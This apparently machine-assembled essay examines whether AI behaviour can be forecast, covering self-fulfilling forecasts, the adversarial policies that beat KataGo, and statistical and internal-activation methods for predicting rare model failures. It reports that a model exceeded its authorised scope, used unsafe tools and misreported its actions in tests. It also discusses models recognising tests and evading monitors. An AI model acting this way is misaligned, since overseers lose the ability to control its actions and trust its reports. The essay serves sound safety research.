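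Ismael concludes that determinism does not guarantee a predictor inside the system it predicts. Under determinism, the total state of the universe at one time fixes what happens later. Any smaller set of facts fixes the future only if nothing else exists that could interfere, and nobody inside the universe can check that. Relativity makes the problem worse. What happens here one second from now can depend on anything now within 300,000 km, the distance light travels in that time. If a burst of radiation is heading here from 200,000 km away, it will arrive in two-thirds of a second, and no signal can get here sooner to warn of it.

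Her second reason is that a forecaster's own forecast can be among the causes of the event. This matters much more for AI than the first reason, because distant radiation rarely spoils a forecast about a computer, and Rummens and Cuypers got their result even after granting the forecaster unlimited knowledge and computing power.

The 2024 paper *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* objects that the paradox has no implications for the predictability of deterministic systems. This is right about forecasters who don't affect the system. Rummens and Cuypers accept that people often come close enough to having no effect. Astronomers, for example, can ignore the effect of their calculations on Jupiter's orbit. Similarly, a developer can run a copy of an AI on an isolated machine and not give the result to the original.

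### True forecasts as fixed points

Let p be the announced forecast and R(p) what happens once people or machines have reacted to it. The announcement is true if

p = R(p)

In other words, p must be a fixed point of the reaction, as 0.7436 was for the logistic map. If 0 stands for red and 1 for green, the box has R(0) = 1 and R(1) = 0, so it has no fixed point. Checking these two cases proves this without using the halting problem. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) similarly argues against Victor Gijsbers's claim that undecidability underlies every version of the paradox.

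Economists had already studied reactions that do have fixed points. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani studied published price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains that both used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The theorem guarantees that there is at least one public forecast that will come true if the quantities stay within bounds and the reaction is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps.

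For a single probability, a graph is enough to prove this. The graph of R starts on or above the diagonal line where R(p) = p, because R(0) can't be less than 0. It ends on or below that line, because R(1) can't be more than 1. If the graph has no jumps, it must therefore meet the line somewhere.

Suppose a traffic service announces that the probability of a jam on a bridge is p. Some drivers take another route, so the actual probability is 0.9 − 0.6p. If the service announces 0.9, the actual probability is only 0.36. If it announces 0.36, the actual probability is 0.684. To find a forecast that remains true after drivers hear it, the service solves

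p = 0.9 − 0.6p
1.6p = 0.9
p = 0.5625

If the service announces 56.25%, there will be a jam on 56.25% of such days. It could also find this figure by repeatedly announcing the actual probability that resulted from its previous announcement, because each error is 0.6 times as large as the one before.

That method fails if drivers react more strongly. If the actual probability is 1.2 − 1.5p for forecasts near one half, the true forecast is 0.48. But a service that starts at 0.5 will then announce 0.45, 0.525 and 0.4125, moving further from 0.48 each time. The theorem guarantees that a true forecast exists, but not that a forecaster will find it. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction, including how much people will believe the forecast.

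Repeated experience can sometimes help with forecasting. *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (Kakade and Foster, 2008) describes players who repeatedly choose the best action given a deterministic algorithm's public forecast. The forecasts are often close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy.

The reaction to a forecast may also change abruptly at a threshold. Scriven's example is an election in which some of a candidate's supporters switch sides as soon as a forecast shows the candidate winning. If the candidate gets 52% of the vote after any forecast of 50% or less, and 48% after any higher forecast, no published percentage can be true. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds another limit in a model of markets under uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public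 forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Scriven also claimed that people can defeat statistical forecasts. If the forecaster says that someone will choose from the first half of a list r% of the time, the person can instead do so (100 − r)% of the time. But this doesn't work when r is 50, because the two percentages are then equal. To defeat every percentage, the person needs a rule with a jump, such as always choosing from the first half after a forecast of 50% or less and never doing so after a higher one.

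The same is true of the box. If it lights green with probability 1 − p after receiving a forecast that the probability of green is p, then a forecast of 50% is true. Adding chance to the box therefore makes a true forecast possible, though not a very informative one.

Some reactions have several fixed points, meaning that more than one forecast would come true if people believed it. A bank may fail if everyone believes it will and withdraws their money, but it may survive if everyone believes it is safe. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine which forecast to publish. This is a problem if the forecaster is an AI trained only to be accurate, because its choice of forecast could decide what happens. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study AI forecasters whose predictions influence the world in this way.

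### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that nobody can prove an intelligent AI safe, because the AI could use the same safety forecast to learn for certain what it was going to decide, which they consider impossible. By a safety forecast, they mean a relatively simple procedure that predicts whether the AI's behaviour will stay within acceptable limits. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

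1. No intelligent system can know the result of its deliberation with certainty before it deliberates.
2. If there were a safety forecast for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to know in advance the results of deliberation that affect safety.
3. Therefore, there can be no such forecast.

They defend the first premise as intuitively plausible but do not prove it. They think a decision depends on weighing reasons, and that the result can't be reached without weighing them. They accept that an outsider might predict the decision from detailed knowledge of the mechanism, but expect this to take more computing than the deliberation.

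The premise is plausible for the exact decision, but not for all its properties. A route planner that considers only toll-free roads can't predict which route it will choose until it has compared them, but it can predict that the route will have no tolls. A safety forecast may only need to establish a general limit of this kind.

Ismael gives a different reason why people can't be sure of their decisions in advance. She rejects an argument by Seth Lloyd that relies partly on there being no quicker way to find out what we will decide than to deliberate. She replies that even with a quick simulation, we could use its result to decide the opposite. But people who could do the opposite may not want to. List's friends could tell him that he was about to order a soft drink, and he would still order it. Similarly, an AI that doesn't want to harm anyone could read a forecast that it will harm nobody,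 and the forecast would still be true.

The second premise depends on two further claims. The first is that a sufficiently intelligent system can use any procedure that is sufficiently simpler than itself. But to run a safety forecast on itself, an AI would also need the forecast's inputs, such as its own weights, which a developer can keep on a separate machine. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider such restrictions ad hoc, because they see no way to build a flexible learner that can't learn to do something fairly simple. However, a developer can withhold the data without limiting what the AI is able to learn. Making that restriction secure is an engineering problem, and it may be hard to solve if the AI can write and run code.

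A safety forecast does not always have to be simpler than the AI, contrary to the other claim. A copy of Turing's Manchester program was exactly as complex as the original and predicted it perfectly. Programs that verify small neural networks often use far more computation than the networks themselves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a forecaster could be more complex than an AI without being intelligent, and therefore needing a safety forecast of its own. Verifiers are a counterexample for small networks, but nobody has built such a forecaster for a large language model.

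They also accept that the argument doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts. People can predict with fairly high confidence that they won't have ice cream for dinner, so an AI might predict its own decisions with similar confidence. They therefore direct the argument only at proofs of safety. Because so much is at stake, they want any probabilistic method to have a provable margin of error, and they say no reliable method provides this for generally intelligent systems.

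Random sampling provides part of what they want, but its margin of error applies only to prompts drawn the same way, and only if the model behaves the same outside the test.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's other objection relies on the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby published in 1970. They take it to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls, so anything able to control an advanced AI would be about as complex and dangerous as the AI. That reading is too strong, because a controller only needs to represent the differences that affect what it should do, which may be much less than the whole system. A thermostat controls the temperature of a house without a model of every room, and the controller of the logistic map just had to multiply a deviation by ten.

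The self-prediction argument therefore doesn't rule out safety forecasts, or even proofs of safety, but forecasting is harder when the AI can use the forecast. If a developer predicts how an AI will answer a prompt and then adds the prediction to the prompt, the input has changed, so the developer has to check whether the prediction still holds.

### Forecasts that an AI can read or infer

An AI that reads a forecast of its behaviour won't necessarily do the opposite. Rummens and Cuypers also describe a system that always fulfils any forecast revealed to it. An AI that tries to meet its developer's expectations might behave similarly, so telling it "you will check the figures before you answer" could work as an instruction.

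An AI may also infer a forecast that nobody has told it. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurance agent turns down a driver because of a bad accident record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully and proves the agent wrong. An AI that finds extra monitoring around one file could infer that its developer expects it to misuse that file. Depending on its goals, it might leave the file alone or try to avoid the monitoring.

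A model can also learn from a test what its testers expect. AI developers have reported that their models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently in them. This can happen without any attempt to deceive, since a model may respond differently to an artificial situation.

Test results are a weaker basis for a statistical forecast if the model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a model gives a dangerous response once in 1,000 ordinary uses, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the test runs, the chance of seeing no dangerous response in 3,000 runs rises from 5% to about 22%. If it recognises all of them, no number of runs will reveal the dangerous response. Developers can make tests more like ordinary use and check what the model does after release, but they also need evidence that the model can't tell tests from ordinary use.

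### Withholding the forecast

A developer can often avoid these problems by not showing the AI the forecast. Lewis and Richardson's point about computing time is encouraging, because a developer usually has the weights and can give the forecaster more time than the AI. Secrecy is less reliable if the AI has the same data and enough computing power to work out the forecast itself.

The developer may also reveal the forecast by using it. Rummens notes that even a secret forecast can affect how the forecaster treats the person it concerns, who may then discover the forecast. Scriven advised forecasters to save useful secret data for an occasion when there is a lot to gain, because using the data may make later forecasts less successful. Developers have one advantage over Scriven's forecasters: they can restart a model from saved weights, with no memory of the last run, and use the same secret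 again. This advantage disappears if the model keeps records between runs or if a later model learns from the logs.

A controller may also want a forecast to turn out false. In Scriven's example, astronomers predict the return of a comet, which prompts people to intercept and destroy it. Similarly, if a developer predicts that an AI will delete a database and blocks the command, the prediction fails but the database is safe. The developer needs a conditional forecast of what the AI will do if nobody intervenes and after each possible intervention.

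The most accurate announcement may not give the most control. In the bridge example, announcing 56.25% is accurate, but announcing that a jam is certain would reduce the actual probability to 30%. A service that wanted to keep the bridge clear would therefore have a reason to exaggerate. But if drivers noticed that most of the forecast jams did not happen, they would stop believing the announcements, and the formula 0.9 − 0.6p would no longer describe how they react.

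## A chess program stronger than its forecaster

Even if an AI never learns of a forecast, the forecaster may be too weak to work out what the AI will do. Anyone can read the code of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. If it runs on one processor thread, with its memory cleared and a fixed amount of search per move, it always plays the same move in the same position. A club player still can't reliably predict that move, but can say before the game starts that Stockfish will almost certainly win.

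### Forecasting the result

Chess players make such forecasts with Elo ratings, which go up when a player does better than expected and down when they do worse. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91, and a lead of 800 points gives 1/1.01, or 0.99. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, an article in the magazine *Chance*, describes the 400-point lead as odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

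The formula uses only the results of earlier games, so the forecaster doesn't need the program's code or any understanding of chess. It never predicts a win with certainty, however large the rating lead. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* notes that a player who is 500 or 600 points ahead should still expect an occasional draw.

This forecast gives the weaker player almost no control over the game. Someone rated 800 points below their opponent can expect to score about one point in a hundred games, but knowing this doesn't help them find better moves. They have more control away from the board, where they can refuse to play or switch the computer off. *Cognitive uncontainability*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, similarly points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over.

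### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its goals. It is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as intelligent as the superintelligence.
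4. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

Step 3 fails if the person predicts the decisions by running a copy. A beginner with Stockfish on a laptop can predict every move of another Stockfish with the same settings, without understanding any of the moves. The beginner can also play as well as Stockfish by copying the laptop's moves, but only while they have the laptop.

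Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* avoids this problem by claiming only that people can't predict a stronger program's exact moves "without machine aid". A reader objected there that people could still use pencil and paper to work through the calculations of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In principle they could, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person who managed one position a minute, without sleeping, would need about 380 years to reproduce one second of its search. The obstacle is speed, as in Wiener's warning about machines that act before anyone has understood them.

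The proof also concerns someone who predicts every decision. Anyone who knows the rules can predict Stockfish's move when it is in check and has only one legal reply. Suppose a strong player guesses its other moves correctly nine times in ten. Over 40 such moves, the player has about a 1.5% chance of guessing them all and will get four wrong on average. If the player used these guesses as their own moves, one bad guess could lose the game. People can therefore predict most of a program's decisions without matching its play.

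A forecast of an outcome doesn't have to specify the actions that lead to it. Yampolskiy accepts that people can typically predict an intelligent system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps, and he allows for statistical predictions that are better than chance. Yet he concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow, because safety may only require that an AI never does certain things, and people may be able to predict that, as they can with the route planner that considers only toll-free roads.

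### What a copy can reveal in advance

Although the proof fails, forecasting by running a copy has practical limits. If the copy and the original start together and run at the same speed, the prediction arrives at the same moment as the move. To know the move in advance, the forecaster has to run the copy first or on a faster machine. But if the program searches for a fixed time, the copy on the faster machine will search further and may choose a different move.

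The copy also needs the same inputs as the original, and in chess these include the opponent's future moves. Suppose the opponent has 30 legal moves each turn and the forecaster wants to know how Stockfish would answer every possible sequence of the opponent's next four moves. The forecaster has to run the program for

30 + 30² + 30³ + 30⁴ = 837,930

positions. At ten seconds each, this takes one computer about 97 days.

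A developer can run a language model on a customer's question and check the answer before the customer sees it. This is harder with an agent that sends emails, because what it does next depends on the replies, and the developer can't get a real reply without sending the email. They can preview the agent's actions only until it next needs something from the outside world. After that, they have to guess or simulate the replies.

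Someone who knows an action in advance may also be unable to judge it. If the copy gives up a rook, a beginner may not know whether this is a mistake or the start of a winning attack. Similarly, a developer who knows exactly which 10,000 lines of code an AI is about to write still has to find out what the code does.

### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

People can often forecast what a more capable agent will achieve without running a copy of it. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagined Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky was too weak at chess to predict different moves for the two players, since for either of them he would guess the move that looked best to him. His belief that Kasparov was the better player was a prediction that the final position would be a win for Kasparov.

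His other example is a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. He doesn't need to know where they are starting from, whereas a weather forecast depends on an accurate starting state. But he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

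One reader replied that this is not strange, because all control systems work this way. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, people can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. The driver uses feedback control too. If a road is closed, the driver takes another, so the closure makes the route harder to predict but has little effect on the destination.

This combination of uncertain actions and more certain outcomes is called *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge had tried to write a story about a human with greatly amplified intelligence, and an editor told him that no one could write it.

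The same page uses an imaginary program, RandomBlue, to show that forecasts of the outcome contain information that forecasts of the moves leave out. Before each turn, you assign a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is then the same for both programs, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly.

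Suppose for simplicity that a game lasts five moves, and that on each turn the program has 20 legal moves, only one of which keeps a winning position. You have no idea which one it is, so you give each move a probability of 5%. If Deep Blue always finds the right move, it always wins. RandomBlue has a (1/20)^5 chance of finding all five, or 1 in 3.2 million. When a move surprises you, Deep Blue has probably found something you missed, but RandomBlue has probably blundered.

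In very simple games, even a perfect player's moves may be predictable. Many people know how to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no program can play it better than they do.

### Knowing the goal of a learned system

Yudkowsky's forecast depends on knowing what Kasparov and the driver want. Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that appealing to a known goal doesn't help with learned systems, because finding out the goal already requires the prediction that it is supposed to provide. They consider three views of what an AI's goal, or utility function, is:

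- It may be a summary of what the system tends to do, as when someone says that rabbits desire carrots because they tend to eat them. To know that an AI doesn't want to hurt people, we would then already have to know that it doesn't tend to hurt them.
- It may be something the system acquires in training. A robot that learns to find a red square in a maze may instead have learned to prefer red floors, and may start painting the ground once it gets hold of some paint. Its success in the maze doesn't show which goal it learned.
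- It may be something that engineers write into the system. They accept that this would solve the problem, but say that the most promising AI systems have no such goal, only an error function that training minimises.

They are right that developers can't assume they know a learned system's goal. But if a goal is a summary of behaviour, the charge of circularity is too strong. Using a system's past behaviour to predict its future behaviour is ordinary induction, and Elo forecasts do the same with past game results. Induction can fail when new situations differ from old ones, as when the robot leaves the maze. But people can also test a robot in new situations, and each test gives some evidence about what it learned.

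### How a weak Go player beats KataGo

Even if people know a system's goal, they can be wrong about its ability to achieve it. Go is a board game in which players surround territory with their stones and capture the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, learned the game mainly by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in "visits".

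In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. When it searched ahead, it used the network to predict KataGo's replies.

Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, by leading it to pass too early. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this completely. The team then trained another adversary against the repaired program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which it then captured. This "cyclic" attack also worked against the original program:

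| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The team estimates that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, it would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The adversary loses to amateurs at Go, so it is another counterexample to the idea that predicting a system's decisions requires matching its intelligence. Its predictions didn't have to be exact. They came from KataGo's network alone, without the search KataGo used to choose its moves.

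No set of Elo ratings can fit these results. A score of 97.3% against KataGo would put the adversary about 620 points above it. But KataGo should be rated far above the amateurs, and the amateurs above the adversary. Someone who had seen only the adversary's games against amateurs would have predicted an easy win for KataGo.

KataGo's own forecasts were no better. In the games it lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered the estimate only one move before the adversary captured the ring.

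### Later attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions that occur during the cyclic attack. The original adversary then lost all 50 games against a newer version playing with only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different form of the attack to win 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

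Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They studied later versions of KataGo with more of this training. They also put a version of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and it then learned to beat the adversary. Finally, they built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's type of network was causing the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program:

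| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

These four adversaries all used cyclic attacks. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits with a new trick that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

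The defences helped. One adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They think that training against enough different attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but this would require ways to find attacks with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one method, MADRID, that looks for situations in which an agent fails and does not require training an opponent.

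### When the forecast fails

People knew KataGo's goal about as well as anyone can know the goal of a learned system, since its training rewarded winning and its search looked for winning moves. The forecast failed because KataGo lacked the ability to win in certain unfamiliar positions. So solving the problem that Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise would not be enough to make such forecasts reliable.

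Training by self-play may explain this gap. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that meets only opponents like itself may learn a way of judging groups of stones that works in its own games but fails badly on groups that form rings. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. KataGo's record was still good evidence about ordinary games but misleading about games against an opponent trained to find its mistakes.

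Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so the reported win rates can't be applied directly to other AI systems. But the same problem can arise whenever someone estimates a system's reliability from ordinary use and an attacker can then choose its inputs.

An attacker may not need a copy of the model. A Go expert on the team learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran on a public server. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore may not prevent such attacks if attackers can practise on a similar public model.

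## The GPT-6.1 Astra release decision: forecasting and controlling a large model in practice

OpenAI had every weight of GPT-6.1 Astra and could run as many copies of it as its computers allowed. The company still based its September 2026 decision not to release the model on how it had behaved in tests.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, to handle complex tasks with less human help than before. On 28 September it said it had shelved the launch, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. In some tests it carried on with a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when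 that was unsafe. It also gave false accounts of its actions more often than its predecessor.

The model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a difficult task is finished. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it from doing unauthorised things.

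OpenAI now plans to investigate the cause of the regression and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. So having all the weights had not been enough for OpenAI to explain the problem, and it had not predicted the problem before training. None of these reports gives the number of tests or the failure rate.

A developer in this position can forecast the model's behavior using tests, measurements inside the model, or a second program trained to predict what the model will do.

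### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of uses, and testers run n independent trials of the same kind. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. If they do see none, they can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

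For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, testers who see no failures in 100,000 trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.003%. Over 100 million uses, a rate of 0.003% would still mean about 3,000 failures. The real number may be zero, but the testers can't confirm that from these trials. To lower the limit to one expected failure, they would need 300 million trials without a failure, three times the number of uses.

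The formula uses the number of trials but no information about the model, so a developer who has every weight gets the same bound from 100,000 trials as a customer who pays for 100,000 queries.

A developer needs much less testing to justify holding a model back than to show that it is safe. If a model oversteps its permissions in 10 of 100 representative trials, a similar calculation puts its failure rate above 5%, or more than 5 million failures in 100 million uses. If failures were common, OpenAI could therefore have had good grounds for its decision after fairly few tests.

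### When use differs from testing

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble later use. Running 100 prompts 1,000 times each gives 100,000 trials, but they are not independent samples of what customers will ask. If one prompt in 1,000 always causes a failure, there is about a 90% chance that the 100 prompts include none of these, and repeating them doesn't change that chance.

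New kinds of use are a bigger problem. If 1% of customers' tasks involve a type of tool that nobody tested, and the model fails on 1% of those tasks, it will fail 10,000 times in 100 million uses, more than three times the supposed limit. Testers could not have found these failures by running more trials on the other tasks.

The bound also holds only if testers notice every failure. If their checks catch only half, it doubles to 6/n. A tester who relied on GPT-6.1 Astra's own account of its work would have missed some of the cases in which it overstepped. The bound is weaker still if a model recognises when it is being tested, as some do.

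GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released earlier in September, compared well or badly with the older GPT-5.6 Sol depending on the test. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope, based on a new set of alignment tests. It also described a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute compared the two models in simulated cybersecurity tasks, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

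The institute cautioned that some of this behaviour may have depended on the model knowing it was in a simulation. The two findings are compatible, because a model can stay within its limits more often on ordinary coding tasks and less often on hacking tasks. A bound from one set of tests therefore doesn't apply to the other, or to the next version of the model. OpenAI considered GPT-6 Astra an improvement in staying within scope, and then found that GPT-6.1 Astra fell short.

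### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

The rule of three treats every trial as a pass or fail. A developer can learn more by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, does this by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled reply shows the unwanted behaviour. A query may get a harmless reply in every test and still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000.

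Most of the danger comes from the few worst queries, and a larger set of queries usually contains worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability tends to grow in a regular way. Each time the number of queries rises tenfold, the negative logarithm of that probability shrinks by about the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability | Negative logarithm |
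|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) | 13.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 (forecast) | 6.1 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 (forecast) | 2.7 |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. But according to the forecast, a million queries will probably include one that produces a bad output about once in 15 attempts.

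The researchers fitted this pattern to the ten highest values in each test set. They tested it on several of Anthropic's Claude models from 2024, using up to 100,000 automatically written requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. For most of these experiments, they calculated the probability of one particular harmful reply directly from the model's token scores, in a single pass through the model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the sizes they tried, the average error was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

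They also wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for an AI assistant and forecast how likely the model would be, under the worst of them, to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.14 on the questions that matter most, where none of the instructions in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than not. A model's multiple-choice answers may also differ from what it does when it has tools and a task.

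This improves on the rule of three because it can warn about a failure before anyone has seen one. But it depends on the same assumption. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and they point out that real attackers change their approach in response to the model. Their largest forecasts also extended to only about a thousand times the size of the test set.

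The method would take a lot of computing time to apply to an agent. A tester can easily calculate the probability of a fixed sentence, but an agent can exceed its permissions in countless ways, so the tester would have to run the whole task repeatedly to see how often it does. Running 1,000 half-hour tasks 100 times each takes 50,000 hours of agent time.

### Forecasts from inside the model

A developer with the weights can also measure the model's internal activity. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Vectors* how such a measurement can forecast a behaviour. To find the internal pattern for flattery, they had a model answer questions under instructions to flatter the user and then under instructions not to, and took the difference between its average internal activity in the two cases. This difference is a list of numbers that gives a direction in the model's internal space,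 which they call a persona vector. They did the same for malice and for making up facts.

They then gave the model new prompts and measured how far its activity pointed in that direction just before it began to answer. This measurement correlated with how strongly the answer showed the trait, with coefficients between 0.75 and 0.83. They also fine-tuned models on various datasets, some of them flawed, and measured how far training moved the models' activity along each vector. The size of the shift correlated with the change in behaviour, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

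These are strong results for a measurement that takes a fraction of a second, but a correlation of 0.8 leaves about 36% of the variation unexplained. Much of the first result came from the contrast between prompts that plainly encouraged a trait and those that discouraged it, and the measurement was less reliable for subtler differences. The two models had only 7 and 8 billion weights. The researchers also had to name each trait before they could look for it.

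Nobody has shown that a similar vector can forecast whether a frontier model will stay within its authorised scope. That may be harder to capture than flattery, because whether an action is authorised depends on what the user has said. The same command to delete a file can be right in one conversation and a serious breach in another.

OpenAI wrote that with GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that use the model's internal activity to detect attempts at cyber abuse. Such a monitor only has to detect what is happening now, which is easier than predicting what the model will do next month.

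The rule of three also applies to testing a monitor. If a monitor catches all 300 failures that testers show it, its miss rate could still be as high as 1%. If the model itself had 100,000 clean trials, the two limits together allow about 30 undetected failures in 100 million uses, compared with 3,000 without the monitor. Confidence in the combined figure is only about 90%, because either limit may be wrong. The calculation also assumes that the monitor catches real failures as well as it caught the 300 in the test, which may be false if the model hides what it is doing.

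### Predicting success one question at a time

A benchmark score gives a model's average performance, but a user wants to know whether the model will answer a particular question correctly. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argued that developers should prioritize making such forecasts possible over further improving performance. One of their proposals is an assessor, a separate program that estimates the chance that a given AI will answer a question correctly.

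Members of the same group built one in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They had a language model rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, such as how much specialist knowledge or how many steps of reasoning a question demands. A simple statistical program then learned from a model's past results which demands that model could meet. It correctly predicted success or failure on about 88% of questions for both GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, two large models from 2024. Its predictions on unfamiliar kinds of question were also more accurate than those of assessors that worked directly from the text.

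If a model gets 80% of questions right, an assessor that always predicts success is right 80% of the time, so the 88% should be compared with that baseline. Suppose the model answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong. The assessor flags 160 answers, of which 120 are wrong, and misses the other 80 errors. Its 40 false alarms and 80 missed errors make 120 mistakes, so its accuracy is 88%. If the flagged questions go to a person, 80 of the remaining 840 answers are wrong, and the error rate falls from 20% to 9.5%. That improvement is useful for a help desk, but 9.5% is far too high for an agent that can delete files.

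Assessors of this kind predict whether a model can do something. OpenAI's problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was what the model did when it could continue but didn't have permission. An assessor could in principle learn to predict that, but it would need many examples of overstepping, each correctly labelled. It would also need retraining after each change to the model, since a new version can be both more capable and less restrained.

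### What a controller can see and what it can change

A forecast that a model will overstep is useful only if somebody can act on it. Engineers have long had a mathematical theory of how to control systems, called control theory, and Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that AI researchers should use it more. He divides an AI system into ten layers, from the chips through training and behaviour up to laws and public debate, and proposes that researchers specify each layer's state, what they can measure and what they can adjust.

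In control theory, a system's state is what must be known about it now, along with its later inputs, to predict what it does next. A system is observable if its inputs and measured outputs over time are enough to determine its state. Controllability depends instead on how the available inputs can change the state.

Perrier gives a toy example with two layers, training and behaviour:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise
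y(t) = c·w(t) + noise

Here w is the list of weights, u is the adjustment that training makes at each step, and y is a single score for behaviour, such as toxicity. The list c gives the effect of each weight on the score. Perrier uses one standard method to estimate the weights from the scores and another to choose the adjustments based on that estimate.

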